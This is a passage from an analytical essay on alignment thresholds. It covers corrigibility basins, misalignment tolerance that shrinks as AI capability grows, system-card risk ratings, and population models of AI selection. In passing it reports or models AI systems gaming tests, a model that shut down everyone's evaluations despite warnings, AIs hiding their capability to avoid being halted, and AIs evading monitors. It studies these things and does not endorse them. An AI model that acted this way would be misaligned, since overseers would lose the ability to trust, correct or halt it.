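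Another of Byrnes's examples challenges the idea of a scale. In it, an AI always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It would behave corrigibly well over 99.9 percent of the time, because frogs would hardly ever come up. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, so Byrnes suggests perhaps calling it 0 percent corrigible. If a basin exists, how often a system behaves well is a poor measure of whether the system is in it.

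### The basin's shape and its center

Even with a perfect basin of attraction around the overseer's preferences, a chain of corrigible AIs would reproduce any faults in those preferences as it got closer to them. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, argues that the overseer's preferences may be distorted. The overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, have no interest in arguments against it, or not know which experiences created by powerful AI are safe.

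Dai says that a good outcome would require the people and the AI together to have a basin around the values people really ought to have, if such values exist. But if that basin is broad, it should also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. One commenter replied that corrigibility at least keeps mistakes from becoming permanent. Dai disagreed, because an overseer who won't listen to counterarguments could make them permanent anyway.

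If alignment means fitting what people currently want, Dai's worry is about people rather than the AI's alignment. It still matters for a threshold, because whether a chain ends well would depend on where the people start as well as where the system starts. Testing the AI alone could not show which side of the boundary between good and bad outcomes the people and the system were on.

In a reply to Dai, Demski guessed that there is a broad basin for those who are careful in the right way, which makes it "very thin" in some dimensions and "very thick" in others. It is probably thick for particular questions of value, because a system with sound ways of thinking can find and fix its mistakes about them. The ways of thinking have to start out close to ours, though Demski thinks they are harder to get wrong. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, estimating that at most three people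 were working full-time on the relevant philosophy.

An overall score can be nearly useless for a basin of this shape, even if the basin has a sharp threshold. Suppose the boundary is m + 20k = 0.5, where m is now error about particular values and k is error in ways of thinking. A system in the basin can have an m of almost 0.5 if k is zero, but its k must stay below 0.025 even if m is zero. A limit on total error, m + k, would therefore have to be 0.025 to exclude every system outside the basin. If all combinations of errors were equally common, that limit would also reject 95 percent of the systems inside the basin. Separate limits could be strict for k and much looser for m.

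### Dearnaley's conditions for convergence

Dearnaley is more optimistic about the basin's size. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024) argues that an AI is inside it if it accepts that its goals may be wrong because fallible people made them; that those people would want its goals to match theirs; that any mismatch is a design flaw someone should correct; and that people's wishes come first when they conflict with its own. An AI that accepted all this would try to learn what people value and correct itself, even if its developers had made many smaller mistakes.

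Dearnaley asked GPT-4 whether people would want an AI with the wrong goals to correct those goals. It answered yes, which Dearnaley took as a sign that GPT-4 was already inside the basin. This is weak evidence, because an AI can describe what people want without acting on it. The copies of Claude that gamed their alignment problem could presumably have given the same answer.

A follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), is more demanding. For the process to converge, Dearnaley says, an AI must:

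1. be willing to change its goals, and stay willing for as long as they need improvement;
2. understand that people want it to be aligned, and care about that when it makes changes;
3. make overall progress, together with people, without leaving the basin along the way.

Each condition has its own minimum. An AI doesn't converge if it cares a great deal about human values but won't let anyone change its goals, or if it is willing to change but doesn't care what people want. The third condition also requires skill, since the AI and its human colleagues have to succeed at a large and difficult research project. If they add new errors faster than they remove old ones, they will fail despite good intentions, just as a perfect first system fails in the equation above once each generation adds more than 0.0625.

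### Errors that testing doesn't reveal

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) argues that people and AIs won't be able to keep making this progress. Developers test a system, find a problem, fix it and test again. Gillen expects this cycle to quickly fix every problem they can detect and then "run out of fuel", because the remaining flaws show up only in situations the tests can't reproduce.

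Gillen compares this to designing a new kind of cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. You can fix every leak you find, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so you need a theory of how storms and rust differ from your tests. The equivalent of the storm is an AI that has worked on ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about what it wants. Gillen thinks developers have no good theory of what such an AI would do. Training away the bad behavior they see may remove the evidence of a problem but leave its cause in place.

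A pair of equations shows how this could look from outside. Let v be the error that tests can detect and h the error they can't:

v′ = 0.5v

h′ = 1.1h

Suppose the visible error v starts at 0.3 and the hidden error h at 0.01. After ten generations, v has shrunk to 0.0003, while h has grown to 0.026. After 50 generations, h is about 1.2, and the test results are better than ever. The largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so this chain was never in a basin, but anyone who estimated the eigenvalue from test scores would have gotten 0.5.

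Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, which is more than the argument supports. Gillen reached the estimate by imagining flaws that could pass every available test and judging roughly how likely each is, and admits that this is hard to do without bias. One commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem starting and warn people. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen but thought that many such changes would be too quick. Other commenters compared these changes to losing a religious faith, which often happens in stages.

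Dearnaley replied that a more capable AI can do more of the correcting itself, so progress can continue past the limits of human ability. Gillen answered that the important flaws are those that a nearly aligned AI, on reflection, would see no reason to fix. They disagree more about whether the basin corrects the kind of errors left after testing than about whether it exists.

Gillen's essay also criticizes Max Harms, who had proposed training an AI for corrigibility alone and had relied on the basin argument. Harms later changed his mind to a large extent, writing in late 2025 that the basin picture makes approaching corrigibility step by step look easier than it probably is. One reason is that it conflates how similar two AIs are in corrigibility with how similar they are in design. Two AIs can be almost equally corrigible but have completely different designs, so getting from one to the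 other means building a new mind. And a small change to an AI's design can greatly change how corrigible it is.

If small design changes can have large effects, a successor's errors may not depend continuously on its designer's, and the version of Zubov's theorem for successors would no longer apply. It would also be unclear what "close enough" means, because a system could behave almost exactly like a perfectly corrigible one despite having a very different design. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values, because developers are more likely to recover if they narrowly miss it.

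All the equations so far use the same numbers in every generation, although successors are meant to be more capable. If more capable systems can tolerate less misalignment, errors have to shrink at least as fast as the tolerance does.

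## Why a more capable successor may need better alignment

A weak coding model that tries to get past a failing test by disabling it will often fail, while a stronger model with the same tendency will succeed. If misalignment is measured by how often a model tries this, the two are equally misaligned, but the stronger one does far more harm. Whether a model is aligned enough therefore depends on what it is capable of.

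Let m be a system's misalignment and T(c) the tolerance at capability c, meaning the most misalignment it can have without causing the failure in question. The system is aligned enough when

m ≤ T(c)

The tolerance depends on which failure people have in mind. It is much lower for human extinction, which Critch and Krueger used to set their threshold, than for a wasted week of computing. The formula treats misalignment as one number. If alignment consists of several traits, each needs its own tolerance, and the one for dishonesty might fall much faster than the one for poor judgment.

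### Three reasons tolerance may fall

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) assumes that society will tolerate catastrophic error less and less as a system's capability and potential impact grow, until the permitted error approaches zero. Safety engineers use a similar idea in F-N curves, which set a lower maximum frequency for accidents that kill more people. But how much risk to accept is a choice, and there are reasons to expect tolerance for error to fall even if people keep accepting the same total harm.

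One reason is that a more capable system has more options, partly because people give it more access. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that when a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, it took down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. The model could do this because it could act on the server. If it could only have suggested a command, the researcher would have had a chance to notice the mistake. If each error does twice as much harm, the system must make half as many errors to keep the total harm the same.

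A more capable system may also pursue a slightly wrong aim more effectively. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources. The AI puts a weight of α on people's welfare and 1 − α on a goal of its own. Suppose it could take a little more from people, which would add κ to its own goal for each unit taken and cost people u. It leaves the resources alone only if

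α × u ≥ (1 − α) × κ

Its misalignment, 1 − α, can therefore be at most

u / (κ + u)

The tolerance is 0.5 if κ equals u, 0.1 if κ is 9 times u, and 0.01 if κ is 99 times u. Beyond that, doubling κ roughly halves the tolerance. The formula applies to an AI that no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power. Failure means leaving people worse off than they were before AI, and u is the value of extra resources to people exactly as well off as they were then.

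Mohseni points out that a figure such as 0.1 has no meaning by itself, because it depends on the units chosen for the AI's goal and people's welfare. The claim that tolerance approaches zero holds in any units, but only if κ/u grows without limit, which Mohseni calls "the premise of insatiable goals". Tolerance stops falling at some level above zero if the AI eventually has all the resources it can use, or if technology makes resources more useful to people as fast as it makes them more useful to the AI.

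Capable models may instead fail mostly by acting inconsistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes inconsistent failures, which look more like industrial accidents, from failures that look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In its experiments, models became less consistent as they reasoned longer and took more actions in a row, and larger, more capable models were often less consistent too. If this continues, the argument about wrong aims becomes somewhat weaker, but the argument about options remains as strong, because a model that shuts down everyone's evaluations does the same damage whether or not it had a goal that favored doing so.

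The remaining reason is that people may become worse at finding and correcting errors. Suppose they can accept one uncorrected error per thousand actions. If they catch 90 percent of errors in time, the system can make ten per thousand, but if they catch only half, it can make two. This compounds with the other reasons, so if each error does twice as much harm and people miss twice the share of errors, the acceptable error rate falls to a quarter of what it was.

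*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the difficulty of predicting what a system will do when it is better than people in its field "Vingean uncertainty". An ordinary chess player can predict that a top program will win, but not which moves it will make. Capable systems may also learn to exploit the checks people run on them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that this becomes more likely as capability grows. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike said that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, expected "lots of stuff" to start breaking down once they were.

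### A chain that keeps improving and still fails

Suppose a first system has a misalignment of 0.15, and each successor has 40 percent less than the one before. The tolerance for misalignment starts at 0.20 and halves with each successor, because each is more capable than the last.

| System | Misalignment | Tolerance | Misalignment as a share of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15 | 0.20 | 75% |
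| Second | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Third | 0.054 | 0.05 | 108% |

The third system fails, even though it is the best aligned of the three and has little more than a third of the first one's misalignment. Developers who tracked only alignment scores would have seen steady improvement. A basin of attraction would not prevent the failure, because errors can shrink toward zero too slowly.

To find out when a chain succeeds for good, let misalignment start at m₀ and multiply by r each generation, and let tolerance start at T₀ and multiply by q. After n generations, misalignment as a share of tolerance is

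(m₀ / T₀) × (r / q)ⁿ

Every system in the chain is aligned enough if this share never goes above 1. If misalignment shrinks at least as fast as tolerance does (r ≤ q), the share never rises, so a chain that starts within tolerance stays there. Otherwise (r > q), the share grows without limit, and the chain eventually fails unless the first system is perfectly aligned. If the rates vary from one generation to the next, the share can rise for a while, provided it never passes 1.

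In the example, r is 0.6 and q is 0.5, so the share grows by a fifth each time. Starting with a better-aligned system only delays the failure. If the first system's misalignment were 0.015 instead of 0.15, the sixteenth system would be the first to fail.

Changing the pace of capability growth or alignment work is more effective. If tolerance is inversely proportional to capability, as it nearly is in Mohseni's formula when κ is large, doubling capability halves the tolerance. To stay within it, developers who cut error by 40 percent each generation could make each successor at most 1.67 times as capable as the last. Or they could keep doubling capability but do two rounds of alignment work each time, since two cuts of 40 percent leave 36 percent of the original error.

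### The dispute over partial alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. But in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online material, they write that alignment doesn't have to be perfect for things to go very well, and that someone who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error.

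But they still expect partial alignment to be catastrophic. An AI could act nicely 95 percent of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good future for people, so a mostly aligned AI need not produce a mostly good outcome. They think the tolerance for misalignment in a superintelligence is above zero but far tighter than today's methods could meet.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their argument doesn't depend on fast progress. Even if researchers had plenty of time to practice on weak AIs, they say, the first AIs powerful enough to be a point of no return would differ from those in many critical ways. They think handling these differences would be very hard even for a mature science, and they compare the present field to alchemy. Their argument concerns the third reason, the loss of people's ability to correct mistakes, and would hold even if Mohseni's premise about insatiable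 goals were false.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects a change at a particular point. Transformer reports that he thinks misalignment problems are particularly likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful. The range of things they could do then "expands radically", and includes hiding their actions and deceiving people about them. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, so he evidently doesn't think passing this point makes disaster certain.

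If Amodei is right, tolerance may fall in one large step instead of halving steadily. Suppose it stayed at 0.20 until AI passed human power, then dropped to 0.01. In the example above, developers would have to keep AI below human power for six more generations before misalignment fell from 0.15 to less than 0.01. More gradual progress would help only if they used the extra time to go through those generations before AI passed human power.

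Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on the risk that AI takes power from people, asks for less. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent AI agents and can safely get the main benefits of their abilities, without AIs having taken control. He defines superintelligence as being vastly better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, but it doesn't have to be the most powerful AI possible. Several stricter standards are then unnecessary:

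| Standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely go on to the most powerful AI agents that anyone could ever build |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do so while keeping up with even extremely careless developers |
| Permanent safety | AIs never take control from people |
| Near-term safety | AIs don't take control in roughly the first few decades after superintelligence |
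| Complete alignment | AIs fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection |

The usual argument for complete alignment is that nothing could contain a superintelligence with long-term goals, and it wouldn't let people correct it. It would therefore pursue those goals to an extreme, and the result would be worthless unless the goals were exactly right. Carlsmith takes none of this for granted. People may be able to limit a superintelligence's options, train it to follow rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. It could then be safe to use even if its values differed from ours, because it wouldn't be free to act on every difference.

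Carlsmith's standard still includes a requirement about successors. He wants safe help with designing the next generation of AI, so at least some of the superintelligent systems must choose to keep future systems safe and useful, given the options they actually have. They could help, for example, by reporting that they don't know how to go further safely. People could then stop building successors, in which case the conditions for lasting success wouldn't have to be met at every later level of capability.

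People might not be able to stop increasing AI capability. Carlsmith grants that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while somebody else's AI was already out of control, or while a race with less cautious developers continued. In such a race, competitors would determine how fast capability rises, and so how fast the tolerance for misalignment falls. The safeguards that raise this tolerance might also weaken as AIs find ways around them. Carlsmith's argument shows that complete alignment isn't necessary at a given level of capability, but it doesn't establish how much alignment is necessary.

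### Whether capability can improve alignment

More capable systems may be better at understanding instructions and finding errors, and both would help satisfy the second condition. If each successor removed 55 percent of the previous system's errors instead of 40, misalignment in the example would fall from 0.15 to 0.068 and then to 0.030, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. Tolerance could also fall more slowly, because people with good AI help would catch more mistakes.

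There are some reasons for optimism about alignment. Researchers once doubted that anyone could teach an AI human values, since systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Language models learn from human writing, and the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told the publication Transformer that they now understand human values "fairly innately". He thinks alignment is much easier than expected because progress has been smooth, so developers can learn from many failures. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. He is optimistic about using weaker but aligned models to help monitor stronger ones. Greenblatt says such methods have worked better than he expected.

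A system can understand instructions without being motivated to follow them, though, and better understanding also makes it more capable of deceiving people. Even when newer models are better aligned, greater capability may not be the cause. After the security-exercise incidents of 2026, Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time. It thinks changes to its training environments caused the decline, which would mean that developers had to produce the improvement.

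Bias may also fall as capability rises. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a work of economic theory, considers this case. The people in charge cap the AI's actions and can safely loosen the cap for more capable systems. A weak, biased system would like the looser cap, but it can't pass itself off as capable. The paper also considers a case in which very powerful systems are aligned but intermediate ones are quite biased. Intermediate systems then all face the same cap, and only extremely capable ones get a looser one. In a chain of successors, the intermediate systems would be a dangerous stage to get through before greater capability began to help.

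If people must judge alignment relative to capability, they also need to know how capable a system is. Capability is easy to judge when having more of it brings more freedom, since no system gains by appearing weaker. Mohseni examines the opposite case, in which people would halt a system if they knew it was highly capable. If highly capable systems are fairly rare and hiding is easy enough, they all hide their capability, including well-aligned ones that value continuing to run. Evaluators would then overestimate how much misalignment they could tolerate just when they could tolerate the least. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

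Another reply is that an AI may have no reason to take what people have. A rich economy could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny share of its resources. Mohseni agrees that this lowers the alignment required, but an AI that doesn't care about people and gains nothing from them still has no reason to give them even that small share. If it can meet its goals without taking people's resources, it might leave people alone. But if people also value being able to correct it, they need an AI that cares enough to accept correction.

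### System cards that report better alignment and more risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, provides the clearest case of better alignment together with greater risk. Anthropic believed the model had no significant coherent misaligned goals, according to the passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. But Anthropic explained in its risk report that one reason for concern was the model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at working around restrictions.

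The card compares the model to a mountain guide, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts. People hire skilled, careful guides to take them to dangerous places, so a better guide's clients may face more danger than a novice's. Likewise, if a new model makes half as many errors but each does four times as much harm because people give it higher-stakes work, the expected harm doubles.

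Later system cards don't show risk rising with every gain in capability. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was more capable than Mythos Preview and behaved slightly worse in tests, which is some evidence against the idea that capability automatically improves alignment. Yet Anthropic rated its alignment risk "very low", after correcting a summary that had said "low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model behaved better than Mythos 5 but raised the rating to "low". As with Mythos Preview, better behavior came with a higher risk rating, but this time Anthropic cited its uncertainty after the recent incidents, not the new model's greater capability.

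The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that the company gathers a great deal of data for such decisions and then goes by "vibes". These ratings combine a model's behavior, its abilities, its uses and the quality of monitoring, so they can't measure tolerance. But they show that a developer can reasonably become more worried about a model even after seeing its behavior improve.

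### Lo and Zhao's coevolution model

So far, developers have decided how aligned each successor is. Competition might also decide it, if some AI systems spread faster than others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this as natural selection among lineages, meaning families of AI copies that share the same weights or training recipe. They make these assumptions:

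- In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either provides a service to people, which costs a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies. The first choice counts as aligned.
- With probability p, a failure hits every copy in the lineage at once, and the copies need restoring before they can multiply again.
- People can restore copies and try to favor aligned ones. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
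- The lineage can also restore some copies itself. R is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.
- Over many cycles, the lineages with the highest long-run growth take over.

Alignment works like insurance here. It slows a lineage's growth in ordinary cycles, but it brings more help after a failure. If people always favor the right copies, so that s is 1, the share of aligned behavior that selection favors is

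p / c − (1 − p) × R

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Suppose failures happen in 2 percent of cycles and alignment costs 10 percent of a copy's resources. When AI can't restore itself at all, selection favors aligned behavior 20 percent of the time. When AI has a tenth of people's capacity, the figure is about 10 percent, and when R reaches about 0.20, it is zero. AI therefore doesn't have to match people's ability to repair AI systems for this incentive to disappear. A fifth of it is enough.

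People's mistakes weaken the incentive further. Even when R is 0, alignment survives in this example only if s is above about 0.86. Lo and Zhao add that favoring aligned copies takes effort but may benefit everyone, so people may leave the work to others.

The threshold of 0.20 applies only if help after failures is the sole reward for alignment. If people also reward aligned copies in ordinary cycles by enough to cover the cost, selection favors full alignment whatever R is. With s at 0.9 and a cost of 10 percent, the reward must be at least 12.5 percent of a copy's normal yield. Customers who pay for helpful models may already provide a similar reward, but this works only while people control resources that the AI systems need.

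An AI population can also have some alignment but too little for people to survive. In the model, aligned copies help the human population grow and self-directed copies shrink it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If the two kinds of copy have equally strong effects and AI's influence has no upper limit, at least half of AI behavior must be aligned. In the example, restoration alone can support at most 20 percent. If an aligned copy does nine times as much good as a self-directed one does harm, 10 percent is enough, but R must stay below about 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.20, selection still favors some alignment, but the human population eventually dies out if AI can outgrow it without human help. If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction in this model, because the AI population collapses when too few people remain to repair it.

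The loss of alignment can be gradual or sudden. It is gradual if a lineage's ability to restore itself improves without using resources. If improving that ability does take resources, the lineage can put them into serving people or into backup systems. Selection favors service as long as it brings more restoration for the same resources. Once backup systems bring even slightly more, the aligned share drops straight to zero.

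Mohseni finds another kind of tipping point, in a population where AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20 percent of their resources, while misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch 80 percent of the misaligned AIs and take half of their resources, so misaligned AIs keep 60 percent on average, less than the 80 percent that aligned AIs keep. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. Misaligned AIs then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside that population.

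Both models treat alignment as a single number, and neither uses data from real AI populations. They also leave out much of what developers do now, such as retraining a model that misbehaves. Lo and Zhao do consider people who block copies they judge to be self-directed, and find that very strong penalties can favor copies that only appear aligned or evade the checks. Even when people establish alignment, it tends to erode after the restrictions end unless something else rewards it. If greater capability includes greater independence, it could therefore slow the removal of errors while reducing how much error is tolerable.

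Luck can matter as much as the starting point. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao let people's capacity to restore AI grow with the human population. Every run began with the same populations and rules, and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 percent of 1,000 runs, alignment rose within ten human generations above the level people needed to survive. In one successful run, five early failures held back the AI population long enough for people's capacity to grow. In another run, with only one early failure, the AI population grew too quickly and the human population declined toward zero.
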